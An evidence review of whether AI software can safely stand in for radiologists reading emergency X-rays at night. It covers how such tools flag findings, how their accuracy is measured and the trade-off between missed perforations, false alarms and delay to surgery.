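# Using AI to read emergency X-rays at night without a radiologist: the evidence on safety

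## How emergency X-rays are read at night, and what the AI tools do

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body. Its oldest tool is the radiograph, a plain X-ray image on which bone looks white and air looks black. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images, which show much that a radiograph does not. Radiographers take the images. Radiologists, who are doctors with years of specialist training, interpret them and write the reports that other doctors rely on.

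Emergency departments need radiographs at every hour, but many hospitals have no radiologist in the building at night, so whoever is treating the patient reads the image first. According to *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs*, that may be anyone from an intern to a consultant, or a nurse practitioner or physiotherapist. Junior doctors report most trauma radiographs worldwide, according to *After-hour trauma-radiograph interpretation in the emergency centre of a District Hospital* (Liu, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2022). Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that searches a radiograph for a fracture, a collapsed lung or some other abnormality and shows its result to the treating doctor. Whether that software can safely stand in for the missing radiologist matters most when the image bears on an urgent operation.

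### One patient at 3 a.m.

A man arrives with sudden, severe abdominal pain. The emergency doctor finds his abdomen rigid and suspects a perforation, a hole in the stomach or bowel that lets gas and fluid escape into the abdominal cavity. She calls the surgeon on duty and orders imaging.

Ideally that image is a CT scan. *Perforated and bleeding peptic ulcer* (Tarasconi, Coccolini and colleagues, 2020), an international surgical guideline, recommends CT for a suspected perforated ulcer, or X-rays of the chest and abdomen first if CT is not promptly available. In that case, the radiographer sits the man upright so that any free gas in the abdomen (pneumoperitoneum) rises and appears as a dark crescent under the diaphragm. If he is in too much pain to sit, an X-ray taken with him lying on his left side is about as accurate.

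The radiographer sees the X-ray first, and some departments ask radiographers to record an opinion. If the hospital has AI software, a copy of the image is also sent to it. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at a children's emergency department in Leipzig, where each X-ray went to the hospital's image archive and a local AI server at the same time, and the server returned an annotated copy that appeared beside the original. The emergency doctor opens the image, with or without an annotated copy, and decides what it shows. Treatment begins on the basis of this interpretation, called the preliminary read, and the surgeon looks at the image next.

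If both of them see the crescent, the surgeon may operate before any radiologist has seen the film. Tarasconi and colleagues hold that free gas on the film justifies surgical exploration in a peripheral hospital without prompt CT, if the patient also has a clear history and signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining that the doctor detects by touch. If they see no crescent, the man may still have a perforation, and he needs a scan at this hospital or another.

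He would have had a CT scan anyway in most British hospitals. In NELA's *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025), which covers emergency bowel surgery in England and Wales, 93.5% of 23,560 patients had CT before the operation. Senior radiologists, who in this audit include trainees from their third specialty year, reported 98.7% of the scans in the most urgent cases, but only 49% of the reports arrived within an hour. Ikram, Mirtorabi and colleagues explain in *Does timely reporting of preoperative CT scans influence outcomes for patients* that one hour is the British standard for a scan that will change treatment at once. The audit found evidence in only a quarter of cases that the two doctors had spoken to each other. The radiologist may also be far away. Outsourced services reported 30.8% of the scans in NELA's *Ninth Patient Report of the National Emergency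 Laparotomy Audit*, which covers cases up to March 2023.

These figures cover patients who had surgery, so they exclude patients whose perforation nobody recognised. NELA (2026) has only now published a first audit of patients with suspected perforation or loss of blood supply to the bowel who did not have surgery.

In the morning, a radiologist reads the night's X-rays and writes the final reports. Any difference from the preliminary read is called a discrepancy, and it is major if it changes treatment. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) describes an American hospital where the day-shift emergency doctor graded each discrepancy from 1 to 4. Grade 1 needed no action, and grade 2 needed a phone call, perhaps to a pharmacy for an antibiotic. Grade 3 meant the patient had to return, for instance to have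 a missed fracture splinted. Grade 4 meant a risk of serious harm, as with free gas under the diaphragm.

### What "no radiologist" can mean

In the man's story, a radiologist was expected to check the X-ray in the morning. Hospitals that say they have no radiologist at night vary widely in whether this happens, and that determines how much harm an AI error would do.

In some hospitals, the radiologist is out of the building at night but reachable. *Guidance regarding on-call and handover for radiology trainees*, issued by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists in March 2021, says a trainee on call must have a named consultant who can advise by telephone and come in if necessary. The College accepts "hot reporting" (immediate reading) of emergency plain films through the night, because the result affects care immediately. Other hospitals buy teleradiology, in which a radiologist elsewhere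 reads the images over a network. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) collected surveys of children's imaging services, in which 38–43% of institutions relied on trainees alone for at least part of the night and 20–30% used teleradiology. A remote service may read CT scans overnight but leave plain films for the morning. Where a radiologist can be reached, the fair comparison for an AI tool is that radiologist's opinion.

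At other hospitals, only the treating team looks at the X-rays until the next day. The American hospital studied by Tranovich and colleagues had no radiologist reading plain films for 8 to 12 hours a night. In Leipzig, surgical trainees with between three months and four years of experience read children's limb films from 16:30 to 07:30, and at least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every film at a conference the following day. Next-day review works well for a cracked wrist, since the child can come back for a cast, but a perforated bowel can't safely wait that long.

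Some films never reach a radiologist, sometimes deliberately. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), a department may delegate interpretation to the doctor who requested the film, such as an orthopaedic surgeon, provided that the doctor records it in the patient's notes. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust has a written policy on which radiographs its radiology staff evaluate and which they leave to others. Some departments have sent an "autoreport", which the Royal College of Radiologists' *CQC Radiology review* defines as a standard automatic reply telling referring clinicians that they must report the image themselves or ask radiology to do it.

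The rest go into a backlog. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* reports that 238,453 radiographs at one large Queensland hospital went without a definitive radiologist's report between 2011 and 2014. The English hospital inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission, found 23,000 chest X-rays from a single year at Portsmouth that no radiologist or suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed. These scandals are old and provide little evidence of how common the problem is today. AI is most tempting where such backlogs exist, because it would provide the only second look at the X-rays. It is also hardest to check there, because the hospital would have no final reports against which to count the software's mistakes.

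### Which urgent operations depend on a radiograph

Surgeons use X-rays to decide whether a broken hip needs fixing or replacing, and whether a broken limb needs an operation, a manipulation or only a cast. A few hip fractures do not show on X-ray, so a patient who still cannot bear weight goes on to have a CT or MRI scan. For a dislocated joint, doctors usually take one X-ray to look for a fracture and another to confirm that the joint is back in place, but if the limb has lost its blood supply, they treat it without waiting for the first X-ray.

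A chest X-ray also guides the treatment of a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, which may need an urgent drain. But doctors treat a tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which the trapped air compresses the heart and great vessels, on physical examination alone.

In the abdomen the radiograph is a much weaker guide. Tarasconi and colleagues give a range of 30–85% for the share of perforations in which free gas is visible on the film; *An Overview of Gastroduodenal Perforation* puts the share of erect chest films without it at 20–30%. Visible gas in a patient with peritonitis can therefore rule a perforation in, that is, give enough reason to act. Its absence cannot rule one out. (CT is better and still imperfect: up to 12% of patients with perforations may have a normal scan.)

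Bowel obstruction is an accepted reason for an abdominal X-ray, but *Reducing Inappropriate Abdominal X-ray Requests in a Surgical Admissions Unit* cites a British national enquiry in which the X-ray helped diagnose it in only 32% of the patients who had one. Rao and Williams (2026), in *Reassurance or Redundancy*, followed 162 abdominal X-rays at an emergency department in Brisbane. Seven patients had CT because the X-ray suggested obstruction, and CT confirmed it in four. Nine others had X-rays that suggested constipation but more pain than constipation would explain. CT showed a length of bowel blocked at both ends in one of them and an abdominal collection in another, and both needed surgical management.

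Plain X-rays are easier to justify for swallowed objects, at least metal ones. The accepted reasons for an abdominal X-ray include swallowed objects that are sharp or poisonous and, in some circumstances, coins and batteries. The X-ray can still be misleading. In both Brisbane patients who had CT to locate an object, the scan revealed a second one.

For other decisions, clinicians normally wait for a different test. After a blow to the abdomen, *WSES/GAIS/SIS-E/WSIS/AAST global clinical pathways for patients with intra-abdominal infections* recommends ultrasound first for patients with unstable circulation and CT for stable ones. Clinicians use the ultrasound to look for fluid, since it detects free gas in only 8% of bowel perforations from injury. Clinicians who search specifically for gas do better, finding 85–93% of cases in the studies that *Overview of point-of-care abdominal ultrasound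 in emergency and critical care* cites, although the rate of false alarms varied widely between those studies.

Software that reads X-rays is most clearly useful to surgeons for images of the limbs and chest. A correct flag might bring the surgeon sooner to a patient at 3 a.m., but a negative result would do harm if it led anyone to cancel the patient's scan.

### How software turns an image into a flag

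Most AI tools for radiographs contain a classifier, a program that takes an image and outputs a number for one finding, such as pneumothorax. To train it, developers gather thousands of old radiographs and label each one 1 if the finding is present or 0 if it is absent. The labels come from old reports, a panel of experts or a better test such as CT.

The program is commonly a convolutional neural network. It passes small grids of numbers over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. The last layer produces a score, *p*, between 0 and 1. Early in training the scores are nearly useless. For each image, the computer calculates a penalty, typically −ln *p* if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is 0. A real pneumothorax with a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 gives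 a penalty of 2.3. The computer then adjusts all the numbers in the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times. Nobody programs in what the edge of a collapsed lung looks like, so the network picks up whatever patterns separate the labels, useful or accidental. Developers must therefore test it on images that they kept out of training, preferably from other hospitals.

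The software raises a flag when a score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, say 0.5. With a lower threshold, the same network catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Two thresholds can give three answers, such as the "definite fracture", "possible fracture" and "no fracture" that doctors saw in Leipzig. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of disease only if someone has checked the scores against how often the disease was actually there.

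Vendors use such scores in different kinds of products. One kind reorders the worklist, the queue of images awaiting a radiologist, so that suspicious images move to the top. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, class this as a workflow aid, separate from tools that detect disease. At night it helps only if a radiologist is working through the queue. If no radiologist starts until 8 a.m., an X-ray taken at 3 a.m. waits at least until then, even if the software moves it to the top.

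A detection tool marks the finding on the X-ray for whoever is viewing it. In an AI-assisted read, the emergency doctor looks at both the X-ray and the mark, and remains responsible for the conclusion.

Clearing tools identify normal images so that no one has to read them. This is harder than finding one disease, because the software has to rule out every abnormality that matters. Its result serves as the report, so the read is autonomous. A read is also autonomous when a clinician acts on an AI result and no one has interpreted the image. A detection tool can therefore end up being used autonomously, for example at the end of a long shift, without any change to the software.

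Report-writing tools generate the text of X-ray reports. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a named human author to review and approve all such text, and warns against AI-generated formats that imply more scrutiny than anyone has given. Fluent reports generated at night carry this risk.

### How to measure whether the flag is right

Take 1,000 imaginary patients who have chest radiographs at night, 50 of whom have a pneumothorax.

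| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI clears | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the software clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%.

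A doctor looking at a flag also needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value. Here, 45 of the 140 flagged patients have the condition, or 32%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the condition, which is 855 of 860, or 99.4%. That figure is high partly because only 50 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. Software that cleared all of them without examining any images would score 95%.

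Predictive values move with prevalence. In Leipzig, Deffaa and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, not far above the imaginary tool's. Yet 92.2% of the positive results were right, mainly because fractures were so common, at 44% of the children. (The published measures fit a prevalence nearer 38%, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

These numbers all describe performance at a single threshold. To compare tools across every threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate and report the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The area is useful for choosing between tools, but it does not show how many patients the software will miss at the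 threshold a hospital uses.

The counts in the table also depend on knowing who had the condition. The evidence a study uses to decide this is its reference standard, and for perforation the choice of standard can greatly change the measured sensitivity. If the standard were a radiologist's reading of the same film, software that always agreed with the radiologist would have a sensitivity of 100%. Measured against what surgeons find at operation, the same software would miss every perforation whose gas does not show on the film. Tarasconi and colleagues give a range of 15% to 70% for the share of perforations where this happens.

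## The arithmetic of a safe read: missed cases, false alarms and delay

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a reader is wrong, but a missed case and a false alarm can do very different amounts of harm. Su, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Method for Alerting Emergency Physicians*, describe the case that prompted them to build software for detecting free gas. An elderly man came to their emergency department in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, with acute pain in the upper abdomen. He had a chest X-ray and blood tests, felt better after a painkiller and went home. The radiologist on the night shift then saw free gas under his diaphragm and alerted the emergency doctor, but by the time the hospital reached the family, the man had died. If the doctor had wrongly suspected a perforation in a healthy man, the result would have been an unnecessary CT scan.

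### Weighing one error against another

A hospital can compare ways of running its night service by adding up the harm that each would do to the same patients:

expected harm = (missed cases × harm of a miss) + (false alarms × harm of a false alarm) + harm of waiting for a human reader

The harm of a miss is the added chance of death or disability because treatment comes late or never. The harm of a false alarm depends on what follows it, which may be a scan, a transfer to another hospital or, at worst, a needless operation. Even a scan does some harm, though modest. Su and colleagues estimate that an abdominal CT costs 19 times as much as a chest X-ray and delivers 1,000 times the radiation. Waiting does almost no harm if the software answers within a minute, but possibly a great deal if the X-ray sits unread until 8 a.m. A service whose reader makes no mistakes can therefore still do the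 most harm if every patient has to wait for that reader.

The same reasoning gives a rule for one patient. Let *p* be the chance that he has a perforation, given everything the doctor knows, including the AI result. Let *M* be the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Acting as if he is healthy has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and acting as if he has a perforation has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The second choice is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

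That threshold depends heavily on the decision. If the doctor is deciding whether to send the man home, *M* is a death like the one in Kaohsiung and *F* is a needless scan. Suppose, for illustration, that one such death is as bad as 200 needless scans. The threshold is 1/201, so the doctor should scan anyone whose risk is above about 0.5%.

Suppose the decision is whether to wake the surgeon before the scan, with the patient staying in hospital either way. If he has a perforation, not calling delays his treatment by an hour or two. With a needless call, the surgeon loses some sleep or is taken away from someone else. If the delay is four times as bad as the needless call, the threshold for calling is 1/5, or 20%. If the decision is whether to open the abdomen based on the film alone, *F* is a needless major operation. If that is nine times as bad as waiting for the scan, the surgeon should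 be 90% sure before operating.

No single cut-off can suit all these decisions. Su and colleagues kept the default of 0.5. If the scores are true probabilities, that cut-off is right only when a missed perforation and a false alarm do equal harm, and hardly any doctor would accept that they do.

### A thousand patients with abdominal pain

Suppose 1,000 patients with abdominal pain have an erect chest X-ray at night, and 50 of them have a perforation. Free gas is visible on 85% of those 50 patients' films, the rate that *Reappraisal of radiographic signs of pneumoperitoneum at emergency department* gives for patients with surgically proven perforations. The software has a sensitivity of 87.5% for visible gas and a specificity of 82.5%, the figures from Su and colleagues' test on 80 films.

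The gas shows on the X-ray in 42 or 43 of the 50 patients with a perforation. The software flags about 37 of the 50 and misses the other 13. A good radiologist could have seen the gas in about five of those 13, and in the rest the film showed no gas. Among the 950 patients without a perforation, the software raises about 166 false alarms. It therefore flags 203 patients, of whom 18% have a perforation, and gives 797 a clear result, of whom 1.6% have one.

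Under the invented thresholds above, a clear result does not justify discharge, because the remaining 1.6% risk is more than three times the 0.5% limit. A flag easily justifies a scan but falls just short of justifying a call to the surgeon.

The exact figure of 200 scans per miss matters less than it may seem to. The cleared group contains 784 patients without a perforation and 13 with one, so scanning all of them would mean about 60 needless scans for each perforation found, assuming CT misses none. Anyone who thinks a missed perforation is worse than 60 needless scans should want these patients scanned, regardless of the software's result.

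Changing only the number of patients with a perforation gives quite different results from the same software.

| Perforations per 1,000 patients | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Cleared patients with a perforation | Needless scans per perforation found among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 174 | 2% | 0.16% | about 640 |
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 166 | 18% | 1.6% | about 60 |
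| 200 | 149 | 51 | 140 | 52% | 7.2% | about 13 |

The top row resembles a department that X-rays nearly everyone with a stomach ache, and the bottom row one that X-rays only patients with a rigid abdomen. In the top row, patients with a clear result have a perforation risk below 0.5%, but their risk was only 0.5% before the X-ray. In Su and colleagues' test set, half the patients had a perforation, and 35 of the 42 flags (83%) were correct. A hospital using the software would see a lower percentage, because fewer than half of its patients would have a perforation.

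The example's results also depend heavily on its inputs. If gas showed on only 30% of the films, the bottom of Tarasconi and colleagues' range, the software would find 13 perforations and miss 37, and 4.5% of the cleared patients would have a perforation. The example also counts some misses twice, because Su and colleagues' test set included some perforations with no visible gas under the diaphragm. Their 87.5% therefore already includes some of the misses that the 85% is meant to account for. If it included all of them, the software would miss only about six patients, or 0.8% of those it cleared.

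Turning the patient on his left side might help as much as better software. The *Reappraisal* study found free gas on 98% of films taken in that position. Software that read them as well as Su's network reads erect films would miss about seven perforations in 50, roughly the number that perfect software would miss on the erect ones. (Su and colleagues trained their network only on frontal chest films, so somebody would have to build and test the other version.)

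### Why a high negative predictive value can mislead

A 1.6% risk of perforation among cleared patients means a negative predictive value of 98.4%. That figure would look good in marketing, even though the software misses a quarter of all perforations.

In a more extreme published example, *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial tools on X-rays from an emergency department in Alicante, Spain. One tool, ChestView, analysed 346 randomly selected chest X-rays and had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax. Partly because of such values, the researchers conclude that the two tools are "a high-impact safety tool".

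Only four of the 346 patients had a pneumothorax. ChestView found three of them, missed one and raised four false alarms. Its negative predictive value was 99.7% because 338 of the 339 patients it cleared did not have a pneumothorax. Emergency doctors reading the same films found two of the four, and their negative predictive value was 99.4%.

With only four pneumothoraces in the study, ChestView's negative predictive value can't be more informative than its sensitivity. Silva Afonso and colleagues accept that four cases make the sensitivity unreliable, but they argue that the clinical value lies in the negative predictive value, and they regard a negative result for pneumothorax as extremely reliable. ChestView correctly cleared 338 patients, so its negative predictive value would have been 100% if it had found all four pneumothoraces and still 98.8% if it had missed them all.

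A table in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* shows the same thing with a different product. About 2% of the patients had a pneumothorax. As the researchers raised the confidence score required to count a finding, the software's sensitivity fell from 70% to 30%, while its negative predictive value stayed at 0.99 throughout. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* nevertheless suggests using AI for screening in the emergency department because of its high negative predictive value, although the software it tested found only 33% of lung nodules.

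A published negative predictive value holds only for a patient at average risk in the hospital that ran the study. A better figure to carry from one patient to another is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, the factor by which a clear result multiplies the odds of disease. For ChestView it is about 0.25. A tall young man with sudden chest pain and quiet breath sounds on one side might have a 20% chance of a pneumothorax before the X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 4. After a clear result the odds are about 1 to 16, and his chance is still 6%. No sensible doctor would call that ruled out. (And 0.25 itself rests on four patients.)

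### How many cases it takes to show that misses are rare

Suppose a hospital wants good evidence that its software misses fewer than 1% of pneumothoraces. If the software catches every true case in the test, how many cases must the test include?

If the software misses a share *m* of true cases, it catches each one with probability 1 − *m*. The chance that it catches *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. When that chance drops to 5%, an unbroken run is surprising enough for the tester to reject a miss rate as high as *m* with 95% confidence. So the limit is where

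(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 true cases without a miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With one miss, the tester needs about 474 cases to make the same claim.

Only patients who have the condition count towards the 300. At Alicante's rate of four in 346, a hospital would need about 26,000 chest X-rays to find that many, and it would also need a reference standard good enough to reveal the cases that the software missed. The Alicante department took about 44,350 eligible chest X-rays in 2023, so it would need about seven months to collect 26,000. That is a large study, but a group of hospitals could do it.

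Small samples leave miss rates uncertain, for radiologists as well as for AI. The expert radiologist in the Alicante study found all four pneumothoraces, but solving the equation exactly for *n* = 4 gives an upper limit of 53% on the miss rate. That result alone does not rule out a miss rate of one half, though radiologists have a longer record elsewhere. Su and colleagues' network missed five of 40 perforations, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 4% to 27%. No trial could demonstrate a miss rate below 1% for perforation on erect films, because about 15% of perforations show no visible gas on them.

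### What an hour of delay costs

The last term in the sum is the harm of waiting, and we have reasonable evidence of its size for perforated ulcers. In *Delay in source control in perforated peptic ulcer*, Boyd-Carson, Doleman and colleagues studied 3,809 patients in England and Wales who had emergency surgery within 24 hours of admission. Half reached the operating theatre within 7.5 hours, and 10.6% died within 90 days. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death rose by 4% for each hour between admission and theatre (95% confidence interval 2% to 7%). Among the 334 patients in shock, they rose by 6% an hour. Mortality was 9.6% in the quarter of patients who reached theatre fastest and 13% in the slowest quarter.

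Starting from a mortality of 10.6%, a 4% rise in the odds of death adds about 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths for every 1,000 patients with a perforated ulcer who wait an hour longer. For patients in shock, 31% of whom died, an extra hour adds about 13 deaths per 1,000.

Most other cohorts also found lower survival with longer delays to surgery. *Guidelines for Perioperative Care for Emergency Laparotomy*, from the Enhanced Recovery After Surgery Society, cites a Danish national cohort in which each hour of delay lowered the probability of survival by 2.4%, and a small Japanese study of perforation with septic shock in which nobody survived if surgery began more than six hours after admission. But a second Danish cohort, which mixed perforations with obstructions and other emergencies, showed no significant association after adjustment. In *The impact of early surgical intervention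 in free intestinal perforation*, which followed 76 patients with sepsis, survival fell only from 80% in the group operated on earliest to 73% in the group operated on latest.

Older figures show mortality rising much more steeply with delay. *Omental patch repair of large perforated peptic ulcers ≥25 mm* quotes a series in which 22.8% of patients over 50 died after a delay of 12 hours or more, against 5.9% after a shorter delay. Su and colleagues repeat a claim that a delay of more than 24 hours multiplies mortality seven- or eightfold. At the modern British figure of 4% an hour, a 24-hour delay multiplies the odds of death by about 2.6. The British figure is safer to use, partly because it is adjusted for severity.

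The figure is still observational. Some patients wait because they are too ill for an anaesthetic, which makes delay look worse than it is, and others go straight to theatre because they are dying, which does the opposite. The audit did not record how long patients had been in pain before they arrived. It also left out anyone who never had surgery, so the man from Kaohsiung would not appear in such data.

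A broken hip allows far more time before treatment. *Impact of timing of surgery in elderly hip fracture patients* pooled 28 observational studies with 31,242 patients. Those who had surgery within 48 hours had a 20% lower risk of dying within a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when the cutoff was 24 hours. In *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours*, Pankratz, Wolters and colleagues (2026) compared surgery times within the first day at a German trauma centre. One-year mortality was 30.9% with surgery in under six hours, 26.4% at six to 12 hours and 31.5% after that, differences that could have been due to chance.

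*Delay to surgery beyond 12 hours* (Warren, Bretherton and Parker, 2024), by contrast, reports higher mortality after 12 hours in a British database of 10,659 patients. But confounding is a serious worry. In the Swedish cohort of 59,675 patients in *No association between waiting time to surgery and mortality for healthier patients*, fitter patients were more likely to have surgery within 24 hours, so a crude comparison would make early surgery look more beneficial than it is. *Early surgery?* cites a review of 52 studies in which those that adjusted for such differences were less likely to find a survival benefit. A few hours' wait for a radiologist probably makes little difference to whether a patient with a broken hip survives, though it may well mean more hours in pain.

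### When a fast, imperfect read beats a slow, good one

If delay kills, a reader who finds three in four perforations at 3 a.m. may save more lives than one who finds more of them at 8 a.m. This argument for speed fails for the hip fracture, because a five-hour delay does so little harm, but it is worth testing properly for the perforation.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with perforations and can either have the software read their X-rays immediately or wait five hours for a radiologist who sees all visible gas. If the British association between delay and death is entirely causal, waiting adds about 20 deaths. The software misses 106 perforations that the radiologist would have found. It is the better choice only if fewer than 20 of those 106 patients, about one in five, die because of the miss.

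Which read is better depends on where the missed patients spend the night. If they stay on a ward and are scanned a day later, the 4% rule implies about 13 extra deaths among the 106, and the fast read is better. If they go home, the risk is surely much higher, and the slow read is better. This comparison excludes false alarms, and the earlier example had more than three of them for every perforation.

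A hospital rarely has to make that choice, though, because it can act on the flags immediately and still have a radiologist read every film in the morning. The software's misses then do no extra harm, provided that nobody relies on a clear result. In the thousand patients with abdominal pain, 37 with perforations would get attention five hours sooner. That would prevent about 0.7 deaths but cause 166 false alarms, or about 220 for each life saved. Many hospitals would accept this if a false alarm meant a CT scan, but some would not if it meant an ambulance transfer to a hospital with a scanner.

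Even this assumes that a quicker reading leads to quicker treatment. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined software at the University of Chicago that moved CT scans with suspected blood clots in the lungs to the front of the radiologists' queue. During working hours, the average time to a first report on patients with clots fell from 69 minutes to 47. At nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

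They attribute this to the shorter queue outside working hours. Images arrived more slowly then, so a scan seldom had many others ahead of it and moving it forward saved little time. In their computer model, adding a fourth radiologist in the daytime would have removed nearly all of the benefit. With one fewer radiologist at night and a small change in the flow of patients, moving scans forward could have saved almost an hour.

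The possible reduction in waiting time for surgery also looks small. In Boyd-Carson and colleagues' cohort, patients admitted between midnight and 8 a.m. waited a median of about eight hours for surgery, compared with 7.3 hours for those admitted later in the morning. Eliminating that difference would shorten the wait by about 45 minutes and save perhaps three lives per 1,000 perforated ulcers, but slow reading of images can account for only part of the difference. There are no direct measurements to check these estimates against. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, none of which assessed what happened to patients.

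The emergency doctor usually reads the film first, but the largest assumption in the estimate of 0.7 of a death is that only the software looks at it before morning. If the doctor sees the crescent herself, the flag saves no time. The software can help only the patients whose perforations she would have missed, so its benefit depends on how often doctors miss perforations at night.

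## How often clinicians misread X-rays at night

Little is known about how often emergency doctors miss a perforation on X-rays taken at night. Tranovich and colleagues compared three years of overnight readings at an American hospital with the radiologists' reports, and found no missed case of free gas in the log. But they could not find out how many films with free gas the doctors had read correctly. If there were ten, missing none of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

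The two most dangerous errors in the log were misreadings of small pneumothoraces. The hospital sent one patient home with a broken rib and a 3.5 cm pneumothorax, then had to call the patient back. In the other case, the doctor mistook the pneumothorax for fluid around the lung, but the man was already on a ward when the radiologist corrected the reading. Neither patient came to obvious lasting harm.

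### Misses on plain films

Fractures are common enough to give firmer numbers. *Radiologic discrepancies in diagnosis of fractures in a Dutch teaching emergency department* (Mattijssen-Horstink, Langeraar and colleagues, 2020) covers six years of records from a hospital in Nijmegen, where junior doctors could send patients home without showing the X-ray to a senior doctor. The department treated 25,957 fractures and missed 289 that it had X-rayed, 27 of which needed surgery. Ten of the missed fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, out of 1,450 such fractures that the hospital saw. Five of the ten were found within a day, but three took one to six weeks.

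*Errors in fracture diagnoses in the emergency department* (Hallas and Ellingsen, 2006) reports on a small hospital in Arctic Norway with no radiology advice between 3 p.m. and 8 a.m. Surgical interns there missed 40 of 1,323 fractures, a few of them in patients who had not been X-rayed, and diagnosed 21 fractures that did not exist. The interns had noted doubt about the film in 26 of these 61 errors, compared with 9 of 100 correctly diagnosed fractures.

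Some injuries are much easier to miss than others. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* (York, Jenkins and Ireland, 2019) compared Glasgow emergency doctors' readings of 2,947 ankle X-rays with the final reports. The doctors missed 1 of 104 dislocations, 12 of 122 Weber C fractures (a high break of the outer ankle bone that often needs an operation) and 6 of 15 fractures of the navicular (a small bone in the midfoot). The researchers started with 6,886 X-rays but had to drop more than half, mostly because nobody had properly recorded whether the two readings agreed.

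Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with radiology trainees in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*. Two senior specialists in bone imaging reread 1,006 limb X-rays from Finland without seeing the original reports. The original readers had missed 67 findings and reported 32 that were not there. Radiologists had a somewhat lower miss rate than trainees (5.7% against 7.6%), but the difference could be due to chance.

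| Study | First reader | Checked against | Errors | Effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tranovich and colleagues | Emergency doctors, off-hours | Radiologist next morning | 1,044 discrepancies in 16,111 films (6.5%) | 20 return visits (0.1% of films) |
| Mattijssen-Horstink and colleagues | Emergency department doctors, all hours | Radiologist or surgeon, including at later visits | 289 of 25,957 fractures missed (1.1%) | 55% of misses changed treatment; 9.3% led to surgery |
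| Hallas and Ellingsen | Surgical interns, all hours | Consultant radiologist | 40 of 1,323 fractures missed (3%) | 86% of errors changed treatment |
| York and colleagues | Emergency doctors, all hours | Radiologist and orthopaedic surgeon, with the first report in view | 166 discrepancies in 2,947 ankle films (5.6%) | 81 films (2.7%) needed a change |
| Huhtanen and colleagues | Radiologists and trainees, all hours | Two bone specialists, without the first report | 67 findings missed in 1,006 limb films (6.7%) | About 70% of misses affected care |

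The radiologists' higher error rate compared with the Norwegian interns almost certainly reflects differences in what each study team counted and how thoroughly it looked for errors, rather than worse reading by the radiologists.

### Why the rates differ so widely

The share of all films on which a reader misses something is the share of films that are abnormal multiplied by the miss rate on abnormal films. In the Finnish sample, 41% of films were abnormal, so 67 misses in 1,006 films means a miss on about 16% of the abnormal ones. (The published sensitivity of 86% implies 14%.) At the same 16% miss rate, these readers would miss something on 0.8% of all films in a clinic where only 5% were abnormal.

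An error rate per film is nearly useless for judging how often doctors miss rare emergencies. Tranovich and colleagues put serious discrepancies at 0.01% of films. About 7,270 of their films were chest X-rays. If pneumothorax was as common as in the Alicante emergency department, where four of 346 patients had one, the doctors saw about 84 and missed two, or 2.4%. If only one chest film in 500 showed a pneumothorax, they saw about 15, and the same two misses come to 14%. Both miss rates are compatible with the published figure. Only the miss rate among patients with a pneumothorax can fairly be compared with the sensitivity of an AI tool.

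Tranovich and colleagues cite a study of 817 chest X-rays on which emergency doctors had diagnosed pneumonia or possible pneumonia. Radiologists agreed with the emergency doctors on only 52% of them. This figure is a positive predictive value, not an overall rate of agreement, and it doesn't measure how many pneumonias the doctors missed.

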